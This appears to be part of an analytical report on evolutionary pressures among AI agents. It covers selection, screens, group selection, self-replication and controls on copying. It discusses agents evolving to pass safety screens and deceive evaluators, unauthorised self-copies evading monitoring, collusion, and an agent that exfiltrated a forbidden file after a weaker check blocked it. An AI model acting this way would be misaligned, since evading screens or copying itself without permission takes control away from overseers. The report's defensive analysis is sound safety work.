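*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training themselves, even when the data they generated contained nothing openly harmful. Adding a harmless-looking step to an agent's workflow, such as combining several answers, could also increase unsafe behaviour. A single check at launch would miss changes like these. The paper suggests a short round of safety training after a model has trained itself. It also suggests scanning each new tool for weaknesses before the agent stores it, and having a second model check the tool again when the agent reuses it for a different job.

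### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose one variant of an agent cuts corners, which makes it slightly cheaper, and leaves 1.1 successors for every one left by a safe variant. If corner-cutters start as 1 per cent of the population, their ratio to safe agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The two groups are equal in size after *t* generations, where 1.1^*t* = 99, so *t* is about 48.

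Corner-cutters remain a small minority for most of that time, at 2.6 per cent of the population after ten generations and 6.4 per cent after 20. Forty-eight generations take 12 years if each generation is a new model released every three months, but seven weeks if agents rewrite their instructions every night.

The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology, explains the slow start. In the form used by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the change in the average value of a trait *z* over one generation is

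Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + *M*,

where *f* is a variant's fitness, *f̄* is the population's average fitness, and *M* is the average difference in the trait between parents and their successors. The covariance measures how strongly the trait goes together with fitness. If *z* is 1 for corner-cutters and 0 for safe agents, the covariance is about 0.001 when corner-cutters are 1 per cent of the population and 0.024 when they are half. Their share therefore grows by 0.1 percentage points per generation at first and by 2.4 points later.

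Now suppose someone screens agents before copying them. If the screen removes a fraction *q* of corner-cutters and no safe agents, the corner-cutters' share of the population falls when 1.1(1 − *q*) is less than 1, so the screen must remove more than 9.1 per cent of them each generation. If it also wrongly removes 10 per cent of safe agents, it must remove more than 18.2 per cent of corner-cutters.

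These requirements are modest. A screen that misses four corner-cutters in five, but never removes a safe agent, would cut their share from half to 1 per cent in 36 generations. It would not eliminate them if copying sometimes reintroduces the fault, which *M* allows for. If 1 per cent of safe agents' successors start cutting corners by accident, the share settles at about 8 per cent.

### Breeding for low cost

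Selecting for one trait can also change another. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with populations of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers were free, but each token of output cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the model rewrote the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents to make a replacement. A control version had no money and replaced two agents at random each round. Each version ran ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

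| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The agents never learned what the market paid for, and they got no feedback, so they could not have planned this. Charging for tokens favoured instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and agents that did not write out their working usually got the sum wrong.

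The control is the best feature of this experiment because accuracy rose even without selection. The rise apparently happened because the model tends to make instructions more thorough when it rewrites them, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. With selection for accuracy, accuracy rose 57 points between the first and last rounds, but only 27 points more than in the control. Selection for low cost left accuracy 57 points below the control, a larger loss than the change between its own first and last rounds.

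A market that pays for wrong answers is an extreme case, and customers who check the work would soon leave. But customers can always see the bill and often cannot see whether an agent skipped a safety check, so low cost may have a similar effect on safety. Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of task, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### Passing the screen

The main weakness of selective reproduction is that it favours whatever passes the screen. Suppose nine in ten corner-cutters are crude and the rest subtle, and the screen removes half of the crude ones each generation but only 5 per cent of the subtle ones. At first it removes 45.5 per cent of all corner-cutters, far above the 9.1 per cent needed to stop their share from growing, and in ten generations that share falls from 1 per cent to 0.16 per cent.

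Almost all the remaining corner-cutters are subtle, and each subtle one leaves 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 successors for every 1 left by a safe agent. Their share is back to 1 per cent after 52 generations and reaches half after about 157. This happens without the screen getting any worse, because it removes the corner-cutters it can recognise while the others multiply.

Researchers knew about this problem long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from scientists who work with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. One scientist wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that were faster than their parents. Copying rates levelled off for a while, then began to rise again, because the organisms had evolved not to copy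 themselves when given the inputs used in the test. The compilers had asked for surprising stories, so the collection cannot show how often this happens. It does show that a population can evolve to behave differently under test without any member having the evaluation awareness that worries testers of language models.

Harris gives a mathematical version of the problem. In his model, AI programs design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's successors get. That allocation is the program's fitness. He then supposes that it has two parts,

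*f* = *f*~C~ + *f*~D~,

where *f*~C~ comes from real capability and *f*~D~ from deceiving the human evaluators. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, the highest possible fitness is 13, and only a program with the maximum of both can reach it. Harris proves that the population's average fitness approaches this maximum, so both capability and deception approach their highest reachable levels.

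The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes exact copies of itself. Without locked copies or something like them, fitness in the model can fall indefinitely, because a good program may design bad successors. The proof also assumes that capability and deception evolve independently. If time spent deceiving evaluators made a program less capable, the population could end up with less deception than the model predicts. Finally, it assumes that programs do not communicate or respond to one another's behaviour. The proof therefore identifies a danger but cannot be used to predict how soon it would arrive or how serious it would be.

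As a remedy, Harris proposes basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the measure, but they would gain no specific advantage from fooling people. The DeepMind experiment with 100 research agents shows how serious such flaws can be, since its fully automatic grading program accepted 34 false proofs. An automatic grader is still easier to repair than human judgement, and its owner can rerun it on old work. But nobody has an objective score for honesty or restraint, so the remedy is mostly unavailable for these traits.

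Eicher's simulations look at how much better tests would help. They contain no real AI models. Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how good it looks on a safety test and another for how much good it really does. A belief is deceptive if it looks good and does harm. If the two numbers are normally distributed around zero with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

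1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

The deceptive share is 25 per cent when the test is uninformative (ρ = 0), 10 per cent when ρ is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. Models that scored well left more successors. With an uninformative test, this selection raised the share to about 35 per cent, because it favoured beliefs that looked good regardless of what they did.

In another version, Eicher drew 10 per cent of beliefs from a deceptive group and ended with 32 per cent deceptive beliefs, which he calls troubling. These figures overstate the rise, because the final count also included beliefs from the neutral group that looked good but did harm. The neutral group contained some of these because its averages were close to zero.

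Eicher also tried several remedies. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' real value when used alone. Making the evaluators steadily better at telling good beliefs from bad ones cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both with mutation, which created new variants to select from, cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and increased real value without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

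### Cooperation over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early experiment on whether selection makes agents more cooperative. Twelve agents played a donor game for 12 rounds, starting with 10 units each. In each round, a donor could give some of its units to a partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Donors saw what their partner had last given and some information about how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

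The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

Cooperation increased on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined with GPT-4o. Selection favoured the richest agents in all three cases, so the same rule had opposite effects on different models. Even with Claude, two of the five runs failed. Donors in those runs gave 44 and 47 per cent on average in the first generation, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the three successful runs. There may be a threshold of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish one.

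Adding punishment, in which a donor could give up some of its resources to take away twice as much from its partner, also had mixed effects. It helped Claude's agents, which rarely used it. Gemini's agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

These results may not be due to selection alone. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that this bias in rewriting caused part of the trend. Rewriting alone also seemed to change the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' control, which used a newer Claude model, so the concern seems reasonable. But those agents did arithmetic, so the control does not show whether newer models would cooperate in the donor game.

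### Which constitutions survive

Cooperation among agents does not necessarily help people. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studied whether agents would keep giving to humans when doing so slowed their own growth. In his game, some agents farm barley and others hops, and they must trade to brew beer. Each agent then divides its beer between giving to humans and expanding its farm. Farms that expand more leave more successors, so giving beer to humans lowers an agent's fitness.

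Each agent follows a constitution, a short list of written principles that it consults at every decision and that its trading partners can read. Chassang compared four:

- An altruist gives at least half of its beer to humans and trades with anyone.
- An enforcer does the same but refuses partners that do not promise humans at least 40 per cent.
- A norm enforcer also refuses partners that are not selective about their own partners.
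- A pragmatic norm enforcer gives humans less when its partner is selfish, and relaxes its trading rules when sharing becomes rare.

In theory, selfish agents displace altruists because they expand faster. Enforcers, which refuse to partner with selfish agents, fail more gradually. When everyone shares, an enforcer loses nothing by dropping this rule, so the rule can disappear. Selfish agents can then find partners and spread.

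Norm enforcers close this gap, since an agent that drops the rule loses its trading partners. But this works only while selfish agents are rare. Suppose a share *u* of agents are selfish and trade only with one another, and the rest are norm enforcers that give humans a share *s* of their beer. A selfish agent has fitness *u*, and a norm enforcer has fitness (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*). If *s* is one half, selfish agents spread once they exceed a third of the population.

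A finite population with continuing mutations will therefore shift towards selfishness more easily than it shifts back. In a population of ten with very rare mutations, the long-run share of norm enforcers is only 0.2 per cent, according to the paper's formula. In theory, pragmatic norm enforcers avoid this problem because they act selfishly while in the minority, so they are at no disadvantage.

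Chassang then ran simulations with language-model agents. Each simulation lasted 100 rounds and began with 100 farms that had the same constitution. He ran each version ten times.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99.1% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76.3% |
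| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 76.5% |

The pragmatic constitution did best, but sharing declined under all four. In the last 20 rounds, populations that started with any of the first three gave humans only about 6 per cent. Norm enforcers refused so many trades that they produced less, so they gave humans hardly more beer than ordinary enforcers did.

The decline may have been faster than it would be in practice, because Chassang replaced 40 farms every round and had the model rewrite a principle on about a quarter of them to speed up evolution. After each round, agents also revised their constitutions to record what they had learned about growing crops, which could crowd out the principle about humans. Every version combined this rewriting with selection, so we cannot tell from the results how much each contributed.

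The constitutions also work only if agents can read one another's principles. Firms may want to keep those principles secret, and an agent may not follow the principles it displays. Chassang suggests that agents could instead judge partners by their past actions, which would require the kind of agent identification and record-keeping that auditors need.

### Selecting hens, quail and teams

Farmers have faced a similar problem with hens. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the hens that lay the most eggs are often the ones that peck and injure their cage-mates, so breeding from the best layers can reduce the total number of eggs.

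The animal scientist William Muir selected whole groups instead. He housed hens with the same father in cages of nine and chose which families to breed from by how the whole cage performed. Deaths fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. The latter rate was about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. The experiment shows that group selection worked, but it did not compare these birds with hens selected individually, so it does not show how much better group selection was than individual selection.

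*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* provides that kind of comparison for two lines of quail that breeders selected for weight when food was restricted. In one line, they considered only a bird's genes for its own growth. That line gained no weight, and deaths rose by about 0.3 per hatch. In the other, they also counted a bird's effect on its companions, and weight rose by about 0.5 grams per hatch.

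The same approach could work for agents. Suppose two teams each have 100 purchasing agents, with 80 cautious agents in the first team and 20 in the second. The rest order too much. Within each team, agents that order too much leave 1.1 successors for every 1 left by a cautious agent, but the developer copies the first team twice as often as the second.

| Team | Cautious agents before | Over-orderers before | Cautious agents after | Over-orderers after |
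|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmer team | 80 | 20 | 160 | 44 |
| Other team | 20 | 80 | 20 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 180 | 132 |

The share of cautious agents falls within each team but rises from 50 to 58 per cent in the whole population. This gain would not last if selection within teams continued, because agents that over-order would eventually dominate both teams. A developer can avoid this by copying each team as a unit, so that every member is copied equally often.

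*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* states that group selection works best when groups are small, their members are closely related, few individuals move between groups, and no member of a failed group survives to breed elsewhere. These conditions are rare in nature, but a developer that owns a whole team of agents can easily create them by making identical copies and deleting every member of a failed team. A market with a hundred owners doesn't meet these conditions, because agents constantly enter and leave, and no one can delete them all if the market fails.

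Group selection can also favour the wrong kind of cooperation. If a developer copies the teams that earn the most, teams that fix prices will have an advantage. Vallinder and Hughes end by asking how to produce agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against it. Developers could partly address this by including a team's effects on customers and other outsiders in its score, as the quail breeders included a bird's effect on its companions. In Chassang's game, giving beer to humans slows the growth of the whole group, so competition between groups would not preserve this behaviour unless humans chose which groups to copy.

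### Selective reproduction and the five questions

Whoever selects the agents must control which ones are copied and be able to observe the trait that matters, but does not necessarily need access to the agents' internals. A firm can do this with its own agents. A marketplace can influence selection across firms by deciding which agents to list or recommend, though it may be unable to stop a firm from copying an agent privately.

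Selection acts over generations, so it can make future runaway markets less likely but cannot stop one that has already started. It is fastest in agents that rewrite themselves, and harmful traits also spread fastest in those agents.

Screening can work even if only some firms do it, as long as all firms draw their agents from a common pool. A screen that removes 20 per cent of corner-cutters has to cover about 46 per cent of all copying to keep them from increasing. If each firm copies its own agents separately, corner-cutting will keep growing in the firms that don't screen, and their cheaper agents may take customers from the firms that do.

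Testing variants one at a time takes only one test each, but it would miss traits like the hens' pecking, which appear only in groups. Testing teams can reveal these traits but gives fewer results to select from, since 100 agents make only 20 teams of five. Selection also reduces variety. In eight of the ten runs in which tokens cost money, all 20 of the final agents descended from one founder, so a flaw in that founder could have affected them all.

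Adaptation to the screen is harder to prevent here than with the other methods, because selection produces it even in agents that have no information about the screen. A developer can detect some of it by keeping a second set of tests that never influences which agents are copied. If agents improve on the screen but not on the second set, the screen has stopped measuring safety. The developer then has to replace the screen with something other than the second set, which would soon have the same problem if it were used for selection.

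Methods can also spread without anyone copying an agent. Chassang notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack apparently passed on techniques and mistaken beliefs through their message board rather than making full copies of themselves. He compares this with bacteria, which can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria. Retiring the agent that invented a trick therefore does little to stop the trick from spreading if the agent's notes are still on the board.

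## Limiting who may make copies

Copying the good agents and retiring the bad ones works only while people decide which agents to copy. Suppose a purchasing agent in the component market can rent a server and start a second copy of itself there. That copy never goes through the firm's screen. The number of successors it leaves depends on whether it can pay for the server, avoid notice and start more copies.

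### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes two ways AI systems could evolve. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, describes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

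Most evolution of AI systems so far is breeding. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists some of the paper's examples, such as Promptbreeder, which improves a language model's prompts through repeated variation and selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further by picking a coding agent from an archive, having a language model write a new version, and testing it on benchmarks. The new agents can become better at coding, and so at producing their own successors.

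Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that such systems are getting closer to an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that the machine's designers chose the coding tests, and that success on those tests largely determines which agents become parents. He is right about this system. The tests would lose this influence only if an agent could gain successors in some other way, such as by starting copies itself.

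In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators check a system for five properties. The second column applies them to a purchasing agent.

| Property | What it would mean in the component market |
|---|---|
| Replication | The agent can start new instances of itself |
| Inheritance | A new instance keeps its parent's notes, instructions or tools |
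| Variation | The agent can rewrite what it passes on |
| Selection | Instances that obtain more stock earn the money to run more instances |
| Access | The agent can rent servers and make payments |

An agent with all five properties could still be in a breeder scenario if a person approved every new instance. Without replication, an agent with the other four could learn and earn money but would leave no descendants. Permission to copy is therefore the natural place to intervene.

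Breeding AI systems has its own risks. Developers select them for cognitive ability, which might help them escape human control, whereas giving more milk does not help a cow escape from a farmer. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institution, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that selecting for cognitive ability raises the chance of systems deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses chess moves, while a general agent's work includes finding ways around obstacles, some of which are safeguards.

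Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge only behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry responds that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. But AI agents can work at a much larger scale. If an agent fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, while a population of such agents performing a million tasks a day will fail badly about ten times a day.

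### Programs that copied themselves

The best evidence about ecosystem scenarios comes from digital evolution. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of small programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors that introduced variation, and competed for memory and processor time. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that the only selective pressure was for rapid self-replication, because nobody scored the programs.

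The programs became shorter, because a short program takes less time to copy. A program half as long as another can double 20 times while the longer one doubles 10 times, which makes it about a thousand times as numerous if memory does not run out. Some programs then dropped their own copying code and ran other programs' code. Hosts that resisted these parasites appeared next, as did hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, programs later began to cooperate, and cheats invaded the cooperators.

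Giving programs useful work did not remove the conflict. In Avida, another such world, each program had its own protected memory and earned rewards for solving logic problems. Parasites still evolved when the experimenters allowed them, and the struggle between parasites and hosts drove the evolution of more complex functions. Cicala (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, found that tasks shaped how programs copied themselves, and that spontaneous copying changed how the programs evolved to solve the tasks.

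These experiments show that cheating and parasitism need neither intelligence nor intent. But the designers built the environments deliberately, inside closed systems, so we can't infer from them how likely AI agents are to enter a similar one. Ray's programs also had almost nothing to do except copy themselves, whereas today's agents get most of their computing power from people who want work done.

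### Who is doing the selecting

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between firms and between armies could be enough to make selection work against people, even without an ecosystem. AI agents meet the three conditions for selection, and he expects it to favour selfish agents, meaning those that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

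He argues that an agent that breaks the law whenever the likely fine is smaller than the profit can do everything an agent that never breaks the law can, plus some profitable things. Firms that use the second kind of agent lose business to firms that use the first, and rivals copy the more successful firms. As agents prove reliable, firms also stop checking their work and give them broader goals, more money and more control over other agents. One careful developer cannot prevent this, because its agents have to compete with everyone else's.

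Hendrycks's three conditions show that selection occurs, but not which traits it favors. They also hold for dog breeding, which has mostly produced friendly dogs. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, therefore compare AI development to domestication, in which people with foresight choose the traits they want. Firms, buyers and regulators mostly want obedient, helpful agents. A firm whose agent commits fraud can lose customers and end up in court, which makes the agent less likely to have successors.

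Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reply that selection happens at several stages. A developer may select for docility, then a platform for engagement and a criminal for the ability to get past filters. Boudry answers that people are still doing the choosing, much as tobacco companies chose to make cigarettes addictive.

This answer settles who is responsible, but a harmful trait can spread even when humans do all the selecting, as when customers pick the cheapest agents without seeing which safety checks those agents skip. Boudry's point does matter for the choice of remedy. As long as firms and buyers do the selecting, a government can change what they select by fining them, which would be impossible in an ecosystem, or by making the skipped checks visible.

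Boudry agrees that agents reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning outright. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is only partly reassuring, because a parasite that kills every host dies too, while an agent depends on people only as long as they run the power stations and data centres. An agent's descendants would at least start tame, and a commenter on Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors. How long agents would stay tame depends on how quickly they change, and they can rewrite their instructions overnight.

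The two sides also disagree about caution. Müller and colleagues want regulation now, before the evidence is complete, because the worst outcome is so bad. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the same principle delayed useful vaccines and nuclear power. But he endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the case for limits on copying does not depend on which side is right about Hendrycks.

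### What present models can do

To copy itself fully, a model has to obtain its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It then has to pay for or break into a powerful enough computer, start the copy, and keep the copy running when somebody tries to remove it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed RepliBench to test these steps separately. In its 2025 evaluations, models could complete many of the steps in controlled settings and were improving quickly, but they had more trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods. Models have improved since, so those weaknesses may have shrunk.

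More recent statements seem to conflict. The Brighter Side reports that *Evolvable AI* described known agents as incapable of full self-replication. In July, three months after that paper appeared, Müller and colleagues wrote that AI systems had already replicated without an explicit prompt, and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They cite a preprint for each claim. Both statements can be true if "full" self-replication includes survival outside the laboratory. Running a copy on a computer that researchers pay for shows that the copy can start, but not that it can support itself. Müller and colleagues also say that these abilities did not come from evolution, though they could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

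An agent can also reproduce without moving any weights. It can copy its instructions, notes and software to another machine and keep using the same company's model over the internet. This is much easier than copying the weights because the files are small, but the company can stop every such copy by closing the account billed for its use of the model.

### Permits, caps, records and expiry dates

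*Evolvable AI* recommends breaking the evolutionary loop in several places. People would have to approve any step an agent takes to deploy or host itself. Developers would review the origins of adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) and merges (models made by combining several others). Routine tests would make deception a disadvantage. Rana and Singh want firm conditions for release, including a ban on agents acquiring cloud computers by themselves and a way to revoke each variant.

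A permit to create successors has to work without constant human attention. A coding agent may need 30 helpers for an afternoon, and if a person had to approve each one, the firm would soon tell that person to approve everything. The firm can instead approve a total number in advance. The cloud company would then start a new instance only if the request included a valid permit, so the limit would hold even if the agent ignored its instructions.

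A cap on copying should apply to an agent's whole lineage. If each agent may start five helpers, and each helper may start five more, four rounds of copying turn one agent into 781. A shared computing budget avoids this. An agent with 100 hours of computing time can give 20 hours to each of five helpers, and the lineage never uses more than 100 hours, however many further copies they make. A cap limits the damage a lineage can do but does not stop selection within it. A variant with a 10 per cent advantage takes over a population of fixed size as easily as a growing one.

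An agent ID can link an instance to the person responsible for it, and a lineage record adds the instance's parent and what it inherited. Rana and Singh would have developers record prompts, memory, tools, adapters, merges and settings. Suppose the firm with 781 agents finds a fault in one of the first five helpers. With lineage records, it can stop that helper and its descendants, 156 agents in all, and leave the other 625 running. The record must also show which shared files each agent read, or the firm will miss unrelated agents that picked up the fault from a message board.

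Expiry dates help even when nobody notices a problem, because an agent's access to computers and accounts lapses on a set day unless a person renews it. If each copy inherits its parent's date, the whole lineage stops on that day, whereas a lineage whose copies each get a fresh 30 days can continue forever by copying itself once a month.

Rules on inheritance decide what else a successor receives. One sensible rule gives it no more permissions than its parent had. Another requires every copy to start from a version that people have reviewed. If each act of copying has a 1 per cent chance of losing a safety restriction, about 39 per cent of lines will have lost it after 50 generations of copies made from copies (1 − 0.99^50). If every copy comes from the reviewed original, the figure stays at 1 per cent. But successors then lose whatever their parents learned, unless someone reviews the useful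 lessons and adds them to the original.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry advise keeping systems that evolve by design isolated until people have tested and understood the result, according to The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026). The NESS doubts that this is enough, since a deceptive system could appear safe until its release. Isolation still limits how many copies exist when someone discovers the mistake.

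### The arithmetic of a leak

No set of limits will be perfect, so the effect of a few unauthorised copies matters. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 authorised agents, and in each generation 1 per cent of them start a copy outside the permitted system, adding ten unauthorised copies per generation. If monitoring removes these copies fast enough that each leaves 0.8 successors on average, every line of copies eventually dies out. For instance, copies that make a successor every ten days on average, and are removed after eight days, leave an average of 0.8 successors each.

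If one generation has *N* unauthorised copies, the next has 0.8*N* + 10, where the 10 are new arrivals. Starting from zero, the totals are 10, 18, 24.4 and so on, levelling off at *N* = 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. If arrivals stay at ten per generation, the total depends heavily on how quickly monitoring removes the copies.

| Successors per unauthorised copy | Where the total settles |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 |
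| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 200 |
| 1 or more | It keeps growing |

Suppose the firm's authorised population grows by 10 per cent a generation. If the same 1 per cent leak out, new arrivals also grow by 10 per cent a generation. By the 25th generation there are about 98 new arrivals and some 360 unauthorised copies in total, and that total keeps growing at the same rate. Each line of unauthorised copies still dies out, so a test that followed individual lines would not detect this growth. To keep the total steady, the firm would have to cut the leaking share as fast as it added agents.

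Even a population that stays steady at 50 unauthorised copies is not safe, because the copies can change. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare imperfect controls to antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive. Suppose one unauthorised copy in 1,000 is better at hiding and leaves 1.05 successors instead of 0.8. With 50 copies per generation, such a variant appears about once every 20 generations. If the number of successors varies randomly around its average, roughly nine in ten of these variants die out by chance while they are still rare. A lineage that monitoring cannot contain therefore takes hold about once every 200 generations, or around every seven months for agents that copy themselves nightly.

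*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) analyses leaks of this kind and proves that two lineages that would each shrink alone can grow when they interact.

### Limits on copying and the five questions

Limiting who may make copies requires control over what a copy needs, such as computers, accounts and access to a model. It doesn't require access to the agent's internals. Cloud companies and model providers already control much of what a copy needs. If a lineage of copies is spread across several companies, no single company can see all of it, so they would have to share records of which agent each copy came from.

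A permit requirement applies before a copy exists, so it acts faster than any method that responds only after harm occurs, whereas removal has to keep pace with copying. If the copies in the leak made a successor every ten minutes instead of every ten days, monitoring would have to remove them within about eight minutes to get the same result.

Controls on copying can work at first even if only some cloud companies adopt them. Suppose an unauthorised copy would leave an average of 1.6 successors if every company accepted it. If it chooses companies at random and half of them refuse, the average falls to 0.8 and its line dies out. But copies that seek out the lax companies will leave more successors, so that behaviour will spread. This is one reason the press release on *Evolvable AI* calls for centralised control that is "absolute and complete". No present arrangement among competing firms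 and countries comes close to that standard.

Openly released weights weaken this route more than they weaken any other. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, alter it and remove its restrictions. The developer can't recall the copies, and no provider can make them expire. A self-replicating lineage needs only one careless or malicious breeder. If 10,000 people each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing one in a given year, the chance of at least one release would be 63 per cent. Boudry argues that having many independent breeders makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type, which may be true of the average agent but doesn't rule out a single such release. Some controls remain, because copies need computers to run on and cloud companies can check who is renting them. Marketplaces can also refuse agents without a verified owner.

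The work of issuing permits and keeping records grows with the number of copies, but computers can handle this work. Finding out whether different lineages help one another grow is harder, because it requires testing them in combination.

Agents may also get around a limit on copying in ways that do not count as copying. An agent that cannot start a successor can post its methods where other agents will read them, and the permit system would record no new agent. It can also persuade a person to run it again, which the system would record as a properly authorised agent.

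## How the routes compare and combine

A limit on copying works better alongside checks on shared files, because agents can pass on their methods without copying themselves. The other safety methods also have gaps, which the table shows. Limits on copying belong with selective reproduction, but they have their own row because they act much sooner.

| Route | Access needed | When it acts | If only some adopt it | Work as the population grows | Ways around it |
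|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated testing | Working agents | Before deployment | One firm can test with stand-ins | Combinations multiply quickly | Recognising the test |
| Auditing | Logs or market records | Mostly afterwards | Half the firms' logs show 75% of messages | Low for single agents, high for pairs | Using channels that nobody logs |
| Incident reporting | Little at first, much to find the cause | After harm or a near miss | Works if the event affects many firms | Grows slowly | Keeping fewer records |
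| Network design | A map of contacts | As fast as the agents | The owners of hubs may be enough | Grows with the number of links | Finding or creating new channels |
| Rules and incentives | Sight of the conduct | At once, if automatic | A marketplace can bind every firm in it | Grows with transactions, faster for collusion | Loopholes, or a laxer market |
| Selective reproduction | Control over which agents people copy | Over generations | Works if firms draw on a common pool | One test per variant, more for teams | Traits that pass the screen |
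| Limits on copying | Control over computers and accounts | Before a copy exists | Works until copies seek out lax providers | Grows with the number of copies | Spreading methods without copying |

These entries combine arithmetic with separate experiments, and no experiment tried all six routes on the same population. Abdullah X comes close to a direct comparison because it ran six sets of rules on the same confidential-file tasks, but all six sets belong to one route, and only one agent made the decisions.

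### Preventing harm and revealing it

In August 2026, the Australian government published a framework by Gradient Institute that sorts safeguards by what they do. Prevention controls stop a failure from happening. Recovery controls detect a failure that has begun and limit the damage. Assurance activities check whether the other safeguards work, and foundational controls provide what the rest depend on, such as identities and logs.

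Simulated tests and most audits prevent harm only if someone acts on the results. Suppose a simulation has a 90 per cent chance of exposing the runaway component market, and a 50 per cent chance that enough firms lower their multipliers once it does. It would then prevent the runaway 45 per cent of the time. A perfect simulator would raise that only to 50 per cent, while getting every firm to act on the result would raise it to 90 per cent. The DeepMind experiment with 100 research agents is an extreme case, because nobody read the agents' complaints until the run was over.

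Network design, rules and limits on copying can prevent harm directly, and selective reproduction can prevent it in later generations. Incident reporting can reasonably be classed as prevention or recovery, since a report comes too late for the first victim but may protect later ones. Gradient Institute lists shared incident reports as prevention when the owners have an agreement and as recovery when they do not.

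Some preventive safeguards change what agents try to do, and others only block their attempts. In Abdullah X's experiment, the detailed prompt kept agents from trying to send the file, while the better of the two code checks blocked every attempt. In 32 runs, the weaker check blocked at least one forbidden transfer, but in 8 of those runs the agent got the file out later.

The need for either safeguard depends on how tempting a violation is. With no rules, no runs had a violation when keeping the work inside the company and sending it out both had a value of 10. As the value of keeping it inside fell to 2, the share of runs with a violation rose to 21 per cent. Agents still did the work under both safeguards. They finished the job without a violation in about 95 per cent of runs with the detailed prompt and 96 per cent with the better code, compared with 86 per cent with no rules.

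### What becomes more expensive per agent

Testing every pair of agents takes 49.5 tests per agent in a population of 100 and 499.5 in a population of 1,000. The work of watching links, however, stays about the same per agent if each agent keeps the same number of links.

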